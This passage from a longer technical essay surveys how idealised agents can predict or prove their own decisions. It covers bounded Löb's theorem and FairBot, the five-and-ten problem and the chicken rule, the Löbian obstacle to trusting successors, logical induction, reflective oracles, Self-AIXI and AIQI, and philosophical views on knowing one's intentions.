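Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but a real program has to. Slepnev handles this by attaching a length limit to each step of the argument. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a general version. Let □ₙp mean that p has a proof of at most n characters, let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function. If

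$$\vdash \forall k,\ \Box_{f(k)}\,p(k) \to p(k)$$

then there is a threshold k̂ such that

$$\vdash \forall k > \hat{k},\ p(k)$$

The limit f(k) must grow faster than E(c lg k) for every positive constant c. Here lg k is the number of binary digits needed to write k, and E(n) describes how long a proof can become when the system proves that an n-character proof exists. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical theorem provers, in which case f(k) only has to grow faster than lg k.

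This is a very weak requirement. Suppose a program looks for a proof of at most k characters that it returns 1, where k is 10^100. Writing this k takes 333 binary digits. For large k, the proof needs only a fixed number of characters plus a modest multiple of lg k, so it is minute compared with the limit. (Critch shows that the threshold k̂ exists but doesn't calculate it.)

The program tries every shorter text before it reaches the proof, so its running time grows exponentially with the proof's length. Someone who knows Löb's argument can write out the proof directly and learn the output long before the program produces it. The program could write out the proof directly only if its designer had built it to follow the argument instead of searching.

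Critch's main application is the prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This is hard to see because each copy's cooperation seems to depend on the other's, and Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked at first gave either the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one. To prove the result, let p(k) be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code guarantees that a proof of p(k) of at most k characters would make p(k) true, and the bounded theorem then implies that p(k) is true for large enough k.

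If each program simulated the other instead, neither would ever finish. Oesterheld's program avoids this problem by sometimes cooperating at random, but FairBot needs no randomness. LaVictoire and colleagues point out that FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages.

### How proving one's act too early can spoil it

An agent might also use proofs to choose. Suppose it can take $5 or $10, and it knows its own code, A, and the code of the world, U, which pays the agent whatever amount it takes. For each option, the agent looks for a proof that "if A takes this, then U pays that." It then takes the option with the higher proven payment. Some versions of updateless decision theory (UDT), which evaluates an act by what follows logically from the agent's program choosing it, work this way.

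The trouble is that in logic "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. If the agent has proved that it will not take the $10, it can also prove "if I take the $10, I get nothing". It can equally prove that it gets a million. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how this can lead the agent to take the $5:

1. Suppose there is a proof that A takes the $5.
2. Then there is a proof that A does not take the $10.
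3. So there is a proof of "if A takes the $10, U pays 0".
4. A finds this proof before the honest one, compares 0 with 5, and takes the $5.

A proof that A takes the $5 would therefore make A take the $5. Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists, so A takes the $5 instead of the $10. Every statement the agent relied on is true. Even "if A takes the $10, it gets nothing" is vacuously true, because A never takes the $10. Researchers call this kind of conditional a spurious counterfactual, and they call the overall difficulty the five-and-ten problem.

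Step 4 requires the agent to know enough about the order of its search to be sure the spurious proof comes first. This can't be true of every agent, or the same argument would also show that A takes the $10.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) describes an agent that acts on any valid proof that some action is best. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. A separate program searches only for a proof of X, the statement "if the agent takes action 1 it gets 5, and if it doesn't it gets at most 5". If X has a proof, the program finds it and gives it to the agent, which takes action 1. The first half of X is then true, and the second half is true because its condition, that the agent doesn't take action 1, is false. So a proof of X would make X true, and by Löb's theorem X has a proof. The agent checks the proof, finds no mistake, and gets 5 when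 it could have had 10.

That proof searcher is malicious, but Slepnev warns that a designer could build a bad one by accident. If the world program does a long calculation before paying the 10, the intended proof that 10 is better gets longer. The spurious proof can leave out the calculation and stay the same length, so an agent that tries short proofs first may find the spurious proof before the intended one.

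People seem to avoid this without effort. In the discussion of *Decision Theory* (2018), a later part of *Embedded Agency*, Demski imagines someone who knows they will take the $10 and tries to picture taking the $5. They might conclude something absurd, such as that they would have to be blind, but this does no harm because they take the $10 anyway. The agent in the five-and-ten problem has an equally absurd picture of taking the $10, so it takes the $5.

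### Playing chicken

One remedy is to make the agent do anything that it has proved it won't do. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, describes an agent built on this rule, which he developed with Vladimir Nesov. Nesov's first explicit wording was "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". The agent has an oracle, an imaginary device that reveals in one step whether a statement has a proof in S. It then does the following:

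1. If S proves that the agent won't take some action a, take a at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a payoff u such that S proves "if the agent takes a, the payoff is u".
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, short for "playing chicken with the universe". The rule is an ordinary line of code, but the agent never uses it if S is sound, meaning that S proves only true statements. A proof that the agent won't take a would make the agent take a, so S would have proved something false.

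Slepnev tests the agent on Newcomb's problem. A predictor always puts $1,000 in the first box, and puts $1,000,000 in the second if it predicts that the agent will take only that box. The agent then takes either the second box alone (A = 1) or both boxes (A = 2). From the world program alone, S can prove that A = 1 pays $1,000,000 and A = 2 pays $1,000. Suppose S also proved "if A = 1, the payoff is 42". The payoff can't be both 42 and 1,000,000, so S could prove that A is not 1. The chicken rule would then make the agent choose 1, so S would have proved a false statement. If S is sound, then, no such proof exists, and the agent takes only the second box and gets $1,000,000.

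Benson-Tilsen studied agents that have an oracle, know their search order, and try out possible payoffs for each action one at a time. If such an agent can prove that it won't take an action, it can prove every payoff for that action, so it records whichever one it tries first. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that tries 5 first for the $5 and 0 first for the $10 will take the $5. If it tries the largest possible payoff first for both, a proof that it won't take the $10 would lead it to record that payoff for the $10 and take the $10. A sound system therefore has no such proof. Benson-Tilsen showed that trying the largest possible payoff first, which amounts to playing chicken, is the only search order that guarantees the best result for agents of this kind.

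He still called the strategy unappealing because the agent deliberately sabotages its own self-knowledge. It's also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its code would keep the rule, and the rule protects only the agent's reasoning about itself. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a proof-based method that tries payoffs from best to worst. The method reliably finds the best option when it analyses itself. When it analyses a program that always outputs "Low", however, it can prove that the program will never output "Medium", and may therefore conclude that "Medium" would bring the highest payoff even if "High" would bring more.

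The rule also assumes that the agent deduces every consequence of what it has proved. In the same discussion as Demski, Garrabrant notes that an agent whose theorem prover misses some consequences might prove "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take 5", and get caught in the loop through the longer statement.

One proposal for helping the agent recognise and ignore spurious statements was to reject "if P, then Q" when the shortest way to prove it is to disprove P. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes a world where action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 yields 10.

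Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 pays 10, and can also prove that the agent takes it. So it proves that the payoff is 10, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the payoff is 0. This argument can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0". Yet Peano arithmetic is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, so action 1 should pay 10. Peano arithmetic also can't prove that the agent won't take action 1, because that would prove its own consistency too. The misleading statement therefore doesn't depend on such a proof.

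### Ignorance for a limited time

No real agent has an oracle. In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, Vladimir Nesov (2012) gives a finite version of the chicken rule for agents that try proofs in order of length. In Newcomb's problem, the genuine proofs that one box pays $1,000,000 and two boxes pay $1,000 are known to be at most L characters long, and the agent needs N steps to try all proofs up to that length. The agent only has to avoid predicting its act until it has found these proofs. It therefore searches for N steps, and if it reaches any conclusion about its own act in that time, it does the opposite.

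To exclude spurious proofs as well, Nesov extends the guarded period to M steps. Suppose "if A = 1, the payoff is 0" had a proof of at most L characters. Combined with the genuine proof, it would show that A is not 1 in slightly more than 2L characters. The agent would find this combined proof during the guarded period and choose 1, which is impossible if the system is sound. The guarded period therefore has to cover proofs of that length, which is a little more than 1,000 characters if L is 500.

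This method requires the designer to know L. One commenter objected that a longer guarded period changes the agent's code, which might make the honest proofs longer. Nesov agreed that this was possible and said the designer needs a value of L that remains an upper limit after the change.

Once the agent has compared its options and settled on one box, it can prove what it will do and announce it before acting. Knowing its choice is harmful only while the agent is still using proofs to compare its options.

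During the guarded period, the agent can still learn what would follow from each act. Nesov distinguishes unconditional predictability, being able to prove "I cooperate", from conditional predictability, being able to prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". An agent in the prisoner's dilemma needs conditional statements to see that cooperating leads to a better outcome, so it should be able to prove those early and "I cooperate" only later.

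### When the agent can simulate its predictor

Knowing too much about someone else's prediction can cause the same trouble. In Gary Drescher's agent-simulates-predictor problem, a version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has much less computing power than the agent. The agent can run the predictor's program to see whether the second box is full. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more either way, so the agent takes both. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can follow this reasoning, so it leaves the second box empty. The agent gets $1,000, whereas a less powerful agent might have gotten $1 million.

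Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar game. A person and a powerful predictor each write down a whole number from 0 to 10, and each is paid their own number if the total is at most 10. The person writes 9, trusting that the predictor will foresee this. The predictor does foresee it and writes 1.

Nesov's proposed solution is for the predictor to forecast one box only if it can prove that the agent will take one, and for the agent to take both boxes if it discovers within M steps that the predictor has forecast one. If both reason soundly, the agent never discovers this within M steps, because it would then take both boxes and contradict what the predictor had proved. The agent therefore cannot predict the forecast unconditionally within M steps, but it may still be able to prove "if I take one box, the predictor forecasts one box".

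In the comments, Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, objected that this can't work. If the predictor does forecast one box, that can be proved by replaying the predictor's run, in a proof whose length is proportional to the run's. An agent that tries all proofs up to some length will find this one, unless the rule stops the predictor from forecasting one box. Nesov replied that M is very small compared with what the agent could do, and that the agent finds the conditional proof and decides before it has spent enough steps to simulate the predictor. Wei Dai also asked how the agent should know which parts of the world to treat this way. Nesov had no firm answer, but suggested that it might treat all sorts of facts this way. He said that proving the agent and the predictor both settle on one box was an open problem.

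The reply to the first objection seems right but incomplete. It makes success depend on whether the conditional proof is shorter than the replay, but two formal models in *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* show that the outcome can also depend on who trusts whose reasoning. The models use Peano arithmetic and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound.

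In one model of Newcomb's problem, the predictor searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic, and the agent searches proofs in ZFC up to length N. The agent can prove that the predictor's proofs are sound. It can also prove that if it takes one box, the predictor can prove this by replaying the agent's finite run. So the agent proves, in only about log N symbols, that it takes one box exactly when the predictor proves that it does. It then takes one box and gets the million. When the two swap proof systems, the agent takes both boxes and finds the second one empty. A commenter adds that in this case the agent can't even prove that the predictor's system is consistent, so taking both boxes is arguably right.

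### Trusting a successor

An agent may want to rely on choices that it can't compute. Suppose the delivery agent could hand over its work to a much better planner. It can't work out the planner's routes in advance, because if it could, it wouldn't need the planner. It has to show by general argument that the routes will be good. This kind of reasoning is called Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

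If the new planner also discards late routes before choosing, the old agent can prove from the code that urgent medicine will arrive on time. But suppose the new planner works by proof, and takes any route r for which it has proved in S that r is safe. The old agent, which also reasons in S, can show that the planner takes r only if "r is safe" has a proof. To conclude that r is safe, it needs

$$\Box(r \text{ is safe}) \to (r \text{ is safe})$$

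By Löb's theorem, S can prove this only for routes that S can prove safe anyway. The old agent would therefore have to prove each route safe separately, which is the work it wanted to hand over. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. The code of Slepnev's program guaranteed that a proof of "the program returns 1" would make the statement true, but the new planner's code doesn't make a route safe when someone proves it safe.

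Limiting the length of proofs does not help much. For any fixed limit n, S can prove "if r has a safety proof of at most n characters, then r is safe", but only by brute force again, checking every text of up to n characters until it finds a safety proof or confirms that there is none. Critch's bounded theorem is an obstacle to any single argument that covers every limit at once.

The old agent can trust a planner that reasons in a weaker system. PA+1 is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. An agent that reasons in PA+3 can trust a successor that proves in PA+2 that a certain accident will never happen at any step of a program's run. If the accident did happen, PA+2 could also prove that by replaying the run up to that step, so PA+2 would be inconsistent, which PA+3 rules out. But the successor can trust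 only a planner that uses PA+1, and that planner can trust only one that uses plain Peano arithmetic. After three handovers, the last planner has no weaker system in the sequence to pass on to a successor, even though each planner was meant to be better than the one before.

The same limit applies to an agent that will reason in the same system tomorrow. It can't prove today that everything it proves tomorrow will be true, even if it has relied on its own proofs for years without finding a mistake. Logical induction, which assigns probabilities to statements that nobody has proved yet, lets the agent count that record as some evidence. When a direct check takes little work, the agent can avoid the question by making the new planner test every route against the deadlines before setting off. The agent then has to trust the test, which it can read, rather than the planner's proofs.

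## Assigning probabilities to one's own future outputs

An agent that can't prove what it will do can still estimate how likely each act is. The agent at the fork, discussed earlier, can't tell which way it will go because it doesn't know the factors of the large number N in its program. It knows its whole program and its input, so it isn't missing any fact about the world. Even so, 50% for each direction seems a better forecast than 90% for one of them.

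*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes two ways to be unsure what a computer will output. We may not know the input, which might depend on a coin toss we didn't see. Or we may know both the program and the input but not have worked out the result, as when the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. We can resolve this second kind of uncertainty, called logical uncertainty, just by thinking, whereas we have to look at the coin to resolve the first. The agent at the fork has logical uncertainty.

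Ordinary probability theory doesn't let an agent be uncertain about what its own program will return. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. Suppose the agent's program returns "left". That is a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and the agent must be at least as sure of going left as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. The theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner already knows every consequence of what it knows. I. J. Good recognized the problem in 1950.

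Demski and Garrabrant, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explain why starting with ordinary probabilities and updating them whenever the agent proves something doesn't repair the theory. No computable assignment of probabilities agrees with all the consequences of a rich enough mathematical theory, so every hypothesis the agent starts with is wrong somewhere. As the agent proves more, its beliefs swing wildly instead of settling.

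The usual defense of probability theory also sets too high a standard, because it counts the agent as irrational for not having factored N. The defense is that a rational agent never accepts a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But the engineer who chose the prime factors of N can work out which way the agent will go. If the agent offers even odds on each direction, the engineer can take the winning side with no risk.

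### Beliefs as market prices

Garrabrant and colleagues keep the idea of betting but limit who may bet. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. Each day, a theorem prover publishes more consequences of some axioms, and traders buy and sell at that day's prices. A computer must be able to work out each trader's strategy for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

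A trader exploits the market if, judged by what the theorem prover has established so far, its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and the theorem prover proves the statement on day 100. A trader who buys one share a day never has more than $50 at risk, and from then on gains 50 cents every day. A sequence of prices meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits the market.

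The engineer's inside knowledge doesn't violate the criterion. A trader with the factors of one N written into its program can win the bets that depend on that N, but it can't keep winning when the numbers change.

Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. It lists all efficient traders, limits how much each can lose, and combines them into one large trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. On day n it searches for prices at which this combined trader gains at most 2^−n dollars, however the statements turn out. The combined trader's total gains therefore stay below ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = $1. Since the combined trader always includes a fixed fraction of each trader's orders, it would gain without limit if any one of them did. Therefore, no efficient trader can gain without limit.

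### Forecasts that arrive before the computation ends

Suppose a very slow program returns 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms can't prove this in general. Read the numbers as three actions and the program as an agent's own. For each n, let φₙ be the statement "on input n, the program returns 0, 1 or 2". Each φₙ has a brute-force proof, but finding it may take far more than n days. Writing φₙ itself is quick. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for any such sequence of provable statements, the price ℙₙ(φₙ) on day n satisfies

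$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)=1$$

The price of φₙ on day n must eventually stay at or above 95 cents. If it fell below 95 cents infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at such a price, wait until the theorem prover confirmed the statement, and collect at least 5 cents of profit. The trader would never risk more than $1, and its gains would have no limit, which the criterion rules out. The same argument works for any other price below $1.

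Predicting which of the three actions the program will choose is harder. The inductor learns that exactly one of them will happen, so its three probabilities eventually sum to about 1. If some quickly recognizable event always leads to action 0, the inductor learns that too. If no efficient strategy can find a pattern in the outputs, the probabilities approach the long-run frequencies, just as they approach 10% for "the nth digit of π is a 7" if late digits are hard to predict. An agent that faced a new and larger N at every fork would probably eventually assign each direction about 50%.

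The forecasts come earlier than the theorem prover's answers, but they still take a lot of computation. The inductor needs R(n) steps to compute its probabilities for day n. The theorem holds however slow the program is, so a forecast saves computation when the program needs far more than R(n) steps on input n. But R(n) is enormous. The algorithm goes through possible lists of probabilities one by one and checks each against every combination of truth values, of which there are about 10^30 for only 100 independent statements. The delivery agent would get its answer much sooner by running its planner.

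### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

The inductor is a program, so it can assign probabilities to statements about its own prices. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that these probabilities become accurate. If the price of φₙ on day n is 73 cents, then for large n the inductor assigns a probability close to 1 to "today's price of φₙ is between 70 and 80 cents". That probability may not be close to 1 when the price is extremely close to one end of the range.

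That margin turns out to be essential. Consider a sentence χₙ that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents:

$$\chi_n \leftrightarrow \mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n) < 0.5$$

Such a sentence exists, like the self-referential one in the proof of Löb's theorem. If its price is 40 cents, the sentence is true, so a share will pay $1 and traders should buy. If its price is 60 cents, the sentence is false, so a share will pay nothing and traders should sell. A trader who buys one share at any price below 50 cents and sells one at 50 cents or above would trade at every price.

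Garrabrant and colleagues therefore allow only continuous strategies, in which a tiny change in price changes the order only slightly. For example, a trader that orders 100 × (0.5 − price) shares buys two at 48 cents, sells two at 52 cents, and does nothing at 50. Any continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to many kinds of shares at once.

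The price of χₙ on day n provably approaches 50 cents. On any given day the price is a definite number, so the sentence is either true or false. But the price comes so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on, and the share of true sentences keeps returning to about one half. If the threshold is 80 cents, the price approaches 80 cents and the share of true sentences keeps returning to about 80%.

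The result applies directly to a contrarian agent, which goes left on day n exactly when the probability it assigns to going left that day is below one half. Its forecast approaches 50%, which is well calibrated but useless to anyone who wants to know which way the agent will go. No forecast that the agent reads and defies could do better. The agent isn't random, since anyone who computes the probability exactly can work out which way it goes.

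### Trusting one's later beliefs

Löb's theorem keeps an agent from proving that its later proofs will all be right, but a logical inductor achieves a weaker kind of trust in itself. Its probability for a statement today approaches its expectation of the probability it will assign later, so it never settles into a state like "I think this is unlikely, but next week I'll be convinced of it". Garrabrant and colleagues also proved a conditional version, which they paraphrase roughly as

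$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\big(\phi \mid \mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(\phi) > p\big) \gtrsim p$$

Here 𝔼 is an expected value, with φ counted as 1 if true and 0 if false. For example, suppose the delivery agent now thinks it will probably avoid the bridge on some future route. If it learned that after another month of calculation it would be more than 95% sure of crossing, it should be at least about 95% sure right away.

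An inductor can trust its later beliefs in general and still correct for a predictable paradox in them. Let φ be true exactly when its later price is below 50 cents. Conditional on that price being exactly 50 cents, the inductor gives φ a probability close to 0, because φ must then be false. Conditional only on the price being extremely close to 50 cents, it gives φ a probability of about one half.

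An inductor also learns that its axioms are consistent, if they are, but only for proofs of bounded length. For any computable function f, it becomes almost certain, as n grows, that no proof of up to f(n) symbols leads to a contradiction. But it never becomes certain that no such proof exists at any length. This limit matters little to an agent with a deadline, which needs only that proofs of the lengths it will use don't lead to a contradiction.

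### No guarantee for any particular day

All these theorems describe what happens as n grows. If someone replaced a logical inductor's probabilities on day 23 with zeros, the resulting sequence would still meet the criterion. The theorems therefore guarantee nothing about the forecast an agent reads and acts on that day.

The agent also cannot calculate in general how long to wait. Suppose a program could compute, for every provable statement and every level below $1, a day after which the statement's price stays above that level. The price of an unprovable statement has a limit below $1. One could then decide whether any statement is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether its price is below some level after the day computed for that level. No program can decide this for all statements, so no program can compute the days. An agent might still know the waiting time for some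 statements about itself.

Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend their algorithm for practical use and call its running time "abysmal". They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. Solomonoff's method considers every computable hypothesis and no computer can run it, but its basic idea of weighing many predictors against each other is now common in machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm also spreads its computation over all statements instead of concentrating on the one an agent needs, such as "I will go left". An agent with little time would need a way to choose what to think about, which their theory doesn't provide.

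### Oracles that answer at random

A logical inductor slowly improves its forecasts. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, ask instead what perfect forecasts would look like if programs could get them instantly. They imagine an oracle O that any program may consult, including about programs that consult the same oracle. A question consists of a program M, which must eventually return 0 or 1, and a probability p. The oracle's answers must satisfy two conditions:

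- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, then O(M, p) = 0.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer either way and may choose at random. An oracle that meets these conditions for every question is reflective.

An ordinary oracle for the halting problem answers questions about plain programs but not, in general, about programs that consult it. Those programs require a stronger oracle, programs that consult the stronger oracle require one stronger still, and so on forever. A reflective oracle avoids this series because it is allowed to randomize its answers.

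The contrarian program M calls O(M, 0.5) and returns the opposite of the oracle's answer. Let p be the probability that M returns 1. If p were greater than 0.5, the oracle would always answer 1, so M would always return 0 and p would be 0. If p were less than 0.5, the oracle would always answer 0, so M would always return 1 and p would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so p must be 0.5, which means the oracle answers 0 or 1 with equal probability.

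The same reasoning gives the fixed points of two similar programs:

| What the program returns | Chance that the oracle answers 1 | Chance that the program returns 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The opposite of O(M, 0.5) | 50% | 50% |
| The opposite of O(M, 0.8) | 20% | 80% |
| The same as O(M, 0.5) | 0%, 50% or 100% | The same as the oracle's chance |

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle exists that is consistent for all programs at once. A program can use the oracle to find its probability of returning 1, but not which output it will return this time. If the contrarian program queries the oracle twice with the same question, the two answers are independent, so the first cannot be used to predict the second.

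The program in the last row resembles program S, whose output was defined as its own output. Three probabilities are consistent with the program, and it doesn't determine which one the oracle uses. A consistent forecast can also lead agents to a worse outcome. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and both get $10 if they both choose A, $1 if they both choose B, and nothing otherwise. With one reflective oracle, both expect A and choose it. With another, both expect B and choose it, because an agent that chose A alone would get nothing. Both agents predict perfectly in either case, but each gets $9 less in the second.

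Fallenstein and colleagues show that this is true of games in general. When agents use a reflective oracle to choose their best action, they play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle with which the agents play it. With two possible actions, each agent only has to ask the oracle once which action has the higher expected payoff, and the oracle does all the difficult computation.

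No ordinary program can replace the oracle exactly. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses limit-computable oracles, for which a program can print a series of guesses that converge to the right value. There is no general way to tell how close the latest guess is, but an agent with a deadline could still act on it.

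### Self-AIXI

Some theoretical agents use predictions of themselves to choose what to do. The starting point for these agents is AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter defined around 2000. AIXI considers a very large class of possible environments, gives each a probability, and updates the probabilities as it observes more. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward, assuming it will act optimally from then on. Finding the optimal actions requires searching through everything it might do later.

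Catt and colleagues proposed a variant called Self-AIXI in 2023. As *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains, it predicts its own future behavior instead of searching through all future action sequences. If h is the agent's history so far, the two agents choose

$$\text{AIXI: } \arg\max_a Q^{*}_{\xi}(h,a) \qquad\qquad \text{Self-AIXI: } \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

Q is the expected future reward after taking action a, and ξ is the agent's mixture of possible environments. The star means that the agent acts optimally afterwards. Self-AIXI replaces the star with ζ, a mixture of policies the agent might be following. A policy gives the probability of each action after each history, so ζ is a self-model.

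Suppose an agent can choose between two actions at each of the next 20 steps. It has 2^20, or about a million, possible action sequences, and even more plans if later actions can depend on what it observes. Self-AIXI could instead sample 1,000 likely futures for each of its two current options, drawing the later actions from its self-model. This takes 2 × 1,000 × 20 = 40,000 predicted steps. The result is only an estimate, and it reflects how the agent will probably act, which may not be how it should act.

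Self-AIXI still compares its current options, so its choice can be better than the one its self-model predicts. The agent then updates its self-model on the better choice, which improves its next estimates. Over time, it can get the benefits of planning without planning far ahead. But during this process, the self-model is least reliable where the agent is improving on its habits.

Self-AIXI reduces computation only in planning. It still uses the mixture ξ, which makes AIXI uncomputable, and its self-model adds a second mixture. A practical system would have to approximate both, and would save computation only if the approximate self-model required less computation than the search it replaced.

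### Whether the self-model includes the true policy

To learn well, a mixture of hypotheses should give the truth some positive probability at the start, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. If the agent initially gives its true policy a probability of 1/1,024, its total prediction error, measured in bits, is at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits greater than that of a predictor that knew the policy from the beginning. Over a long enough life, the agent's self-predictions must therefore become almost as good as that predictor's.

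This condition is circular for a self-predicting agent, because its policy depends on its self-model, which must already include that policy. A mixture of all computable policies isn't enough, because an agent that reasons with such a mixture is generally not computable, so its policy isn't in the mixture. Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a reflective oracle, using the class of all policies that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. An agent can reason about this whole class using the same oracle, so its own policy belongs to the class. They use this to construct a version of Self-AIXI with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

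Catt and colleagues proved in 2023 that Self-AIXI's results approach AIXI's under certain assumptions. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, regard some of those assumptions as ad hoc and give a proof without them. They assume a grain of truth and an agent that occasionally acts at random, and show that the agent's expected future reward eventually stays within a small amount ε of the best possible.

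The agent sometimes acts at random because it can't correct a mistaken belief about an option it never tries. This randomness also slightly limits how well it can predict itself. In Kim and Lee's exploration scheme, an agent that chooses at random between two options 2% of the time takes the option it considers better 99% of the time. It can know this figure exactly, but it can't know whether it will take the other option on a given occasion.

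Kim and Lee also introduce an agent called AIQI, which has no model of its environment or its own policy. It predicts only its return, a weighted sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less. If each step counts for 90% of the one before, rewards more than 29 steps away make up less than 5% of the total, so the agent can ignore them when it records the return that followed each past action. It then predicts the return of every available action and takes the one with the highest. Hibbard's agent learned from its past in a similar way.

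AIQI's predictions depend on its later actions but don't specify them. It might learn that turning left usually ends well without forecasting its next turn. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI also comes within ε of the best possible results, again assuming a grain of truth. The only general way they give to satisfy this assumption is a reflective oracle, so AIQI avoids planning, but its ideal form is no more computable than Self-AIXI.

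### Predicting oneself as part of the world

Self-AIXI has one model of its environment and another of itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines the two. Its agent considers possible "universes", each containing both the agent and its environment, and predicts its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. Learning about itself can therefore change what it expects of others.

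The difference is clearest in a prisoner's dilemma against a possible copy of oneself. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The agent assigns 80% probability to universes in which the other player runs the same program and makes the same choice, and 20% to universes in which the other player chooses by tossing a coin. In each kind of universe, it considers itself equally likely to cooperate or defect.

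If the agent supposes that it cooperates, the chance that the other player also cooperates is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%, and the agent expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points. If it supposes that it defects, the chance that the other player cooperates is 10%, and the agent expects 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 points. So it cooperates. An agent that modeled the other player separately from itself would put the chance at 50% either way. It would expect 1.5 points from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it would defect.

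This calculation treats the agent's own act as evidence, as in evidential but not causal decision theory. It also requires the agent to assign probabilities to the choice it is making, which some philosophers think an agent shouldn't do while deliberating.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that, given a grain of truth, the agent's predictions of itself and others converge to the true probabilities. When several such agents interact, each ends up with a policy that is close to the best according to its own beliefs, a situation they call a subjective embedded equilibrium. Those beliefs can remain wrong about actions the agent never takes, because it never observes their results. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that wrongly expects to get nothing from taking the $10 will always take the $5. It may predict itself perfectly and never discover its mistake.

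To show that agents can meet the grain-of-truth condition, Meulemans and colleagues use a reflective oracle and a prior that favors universes with short descriptions. Two similar agents take less text to describe than two unrelated ones, so an agent with this prior expects others to be somewhat like itself before it has met any.

This construction saves no computation. It requires more than AIXI does, since the agent must predict itself as well as its surroundings and needs an oracle to do so. Meulemans and colleagues offer it as an ideal to compare practical systems with, including AI agents built on foundation models, which are large networks trained to predict text and other data. These networks also predict actions and observations together, so they can give a probability for their own next action with about as little computation as any other prediction takes. But the convergence theorem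 applies to such a network only if the true universe, including the network itself, is among those the network can represent.

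## Knowing what one will do by deciding it

When a waiter asks a diner what she will have, she normally looks at the menu, decides on the soup and says so. She could have predicted her order from past ones, but she knows it without consulting any evidence about herself. Many philosophers think that agents usually know what they will do next by deciding it, and that they need forecasts mainly for other people's acts and for their own more distant ones.

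### Looking at the world to learn about oneself

People seem to know their own beliefs in a similar way. The philosopher Gareth Evans observed in 1982 that when someone is asked whether she believes there will be a third world war, she thinks about the same things as when she is asked whether there will be one. She considers armies and treaties, and doesn't need to examine her own mind. Philosophers call this transparency.

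Richard Moran explained this in 2001 by arguing that she is making up her mind about the war, and so settling what she believes. Intentions work the same way. She answers "Will I go to the party?" by asking whether the party is worth going to, and her answer to that settles what she intends to do.

Alex Byrne instead explains transparency with a rule of inference: if p, believe that you believe that p. The rule gives the right result even when p is false, because anyone who applies it already believes p. Byrne's rule for intention goes from "I will go" to "I intend to go". It starts from knowledge of what one will do and doesn't explain how one got that knowledge, so Moran's account is more useful here.

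Robert Gordon proposed in 1986 that people also predict themselves by deciding in imagination. To find out what you would do if you heard footsteps in the basement, you pretend that you hear them and decide what to do within the pretense. If you decide to call the police, you predict that you would do so.

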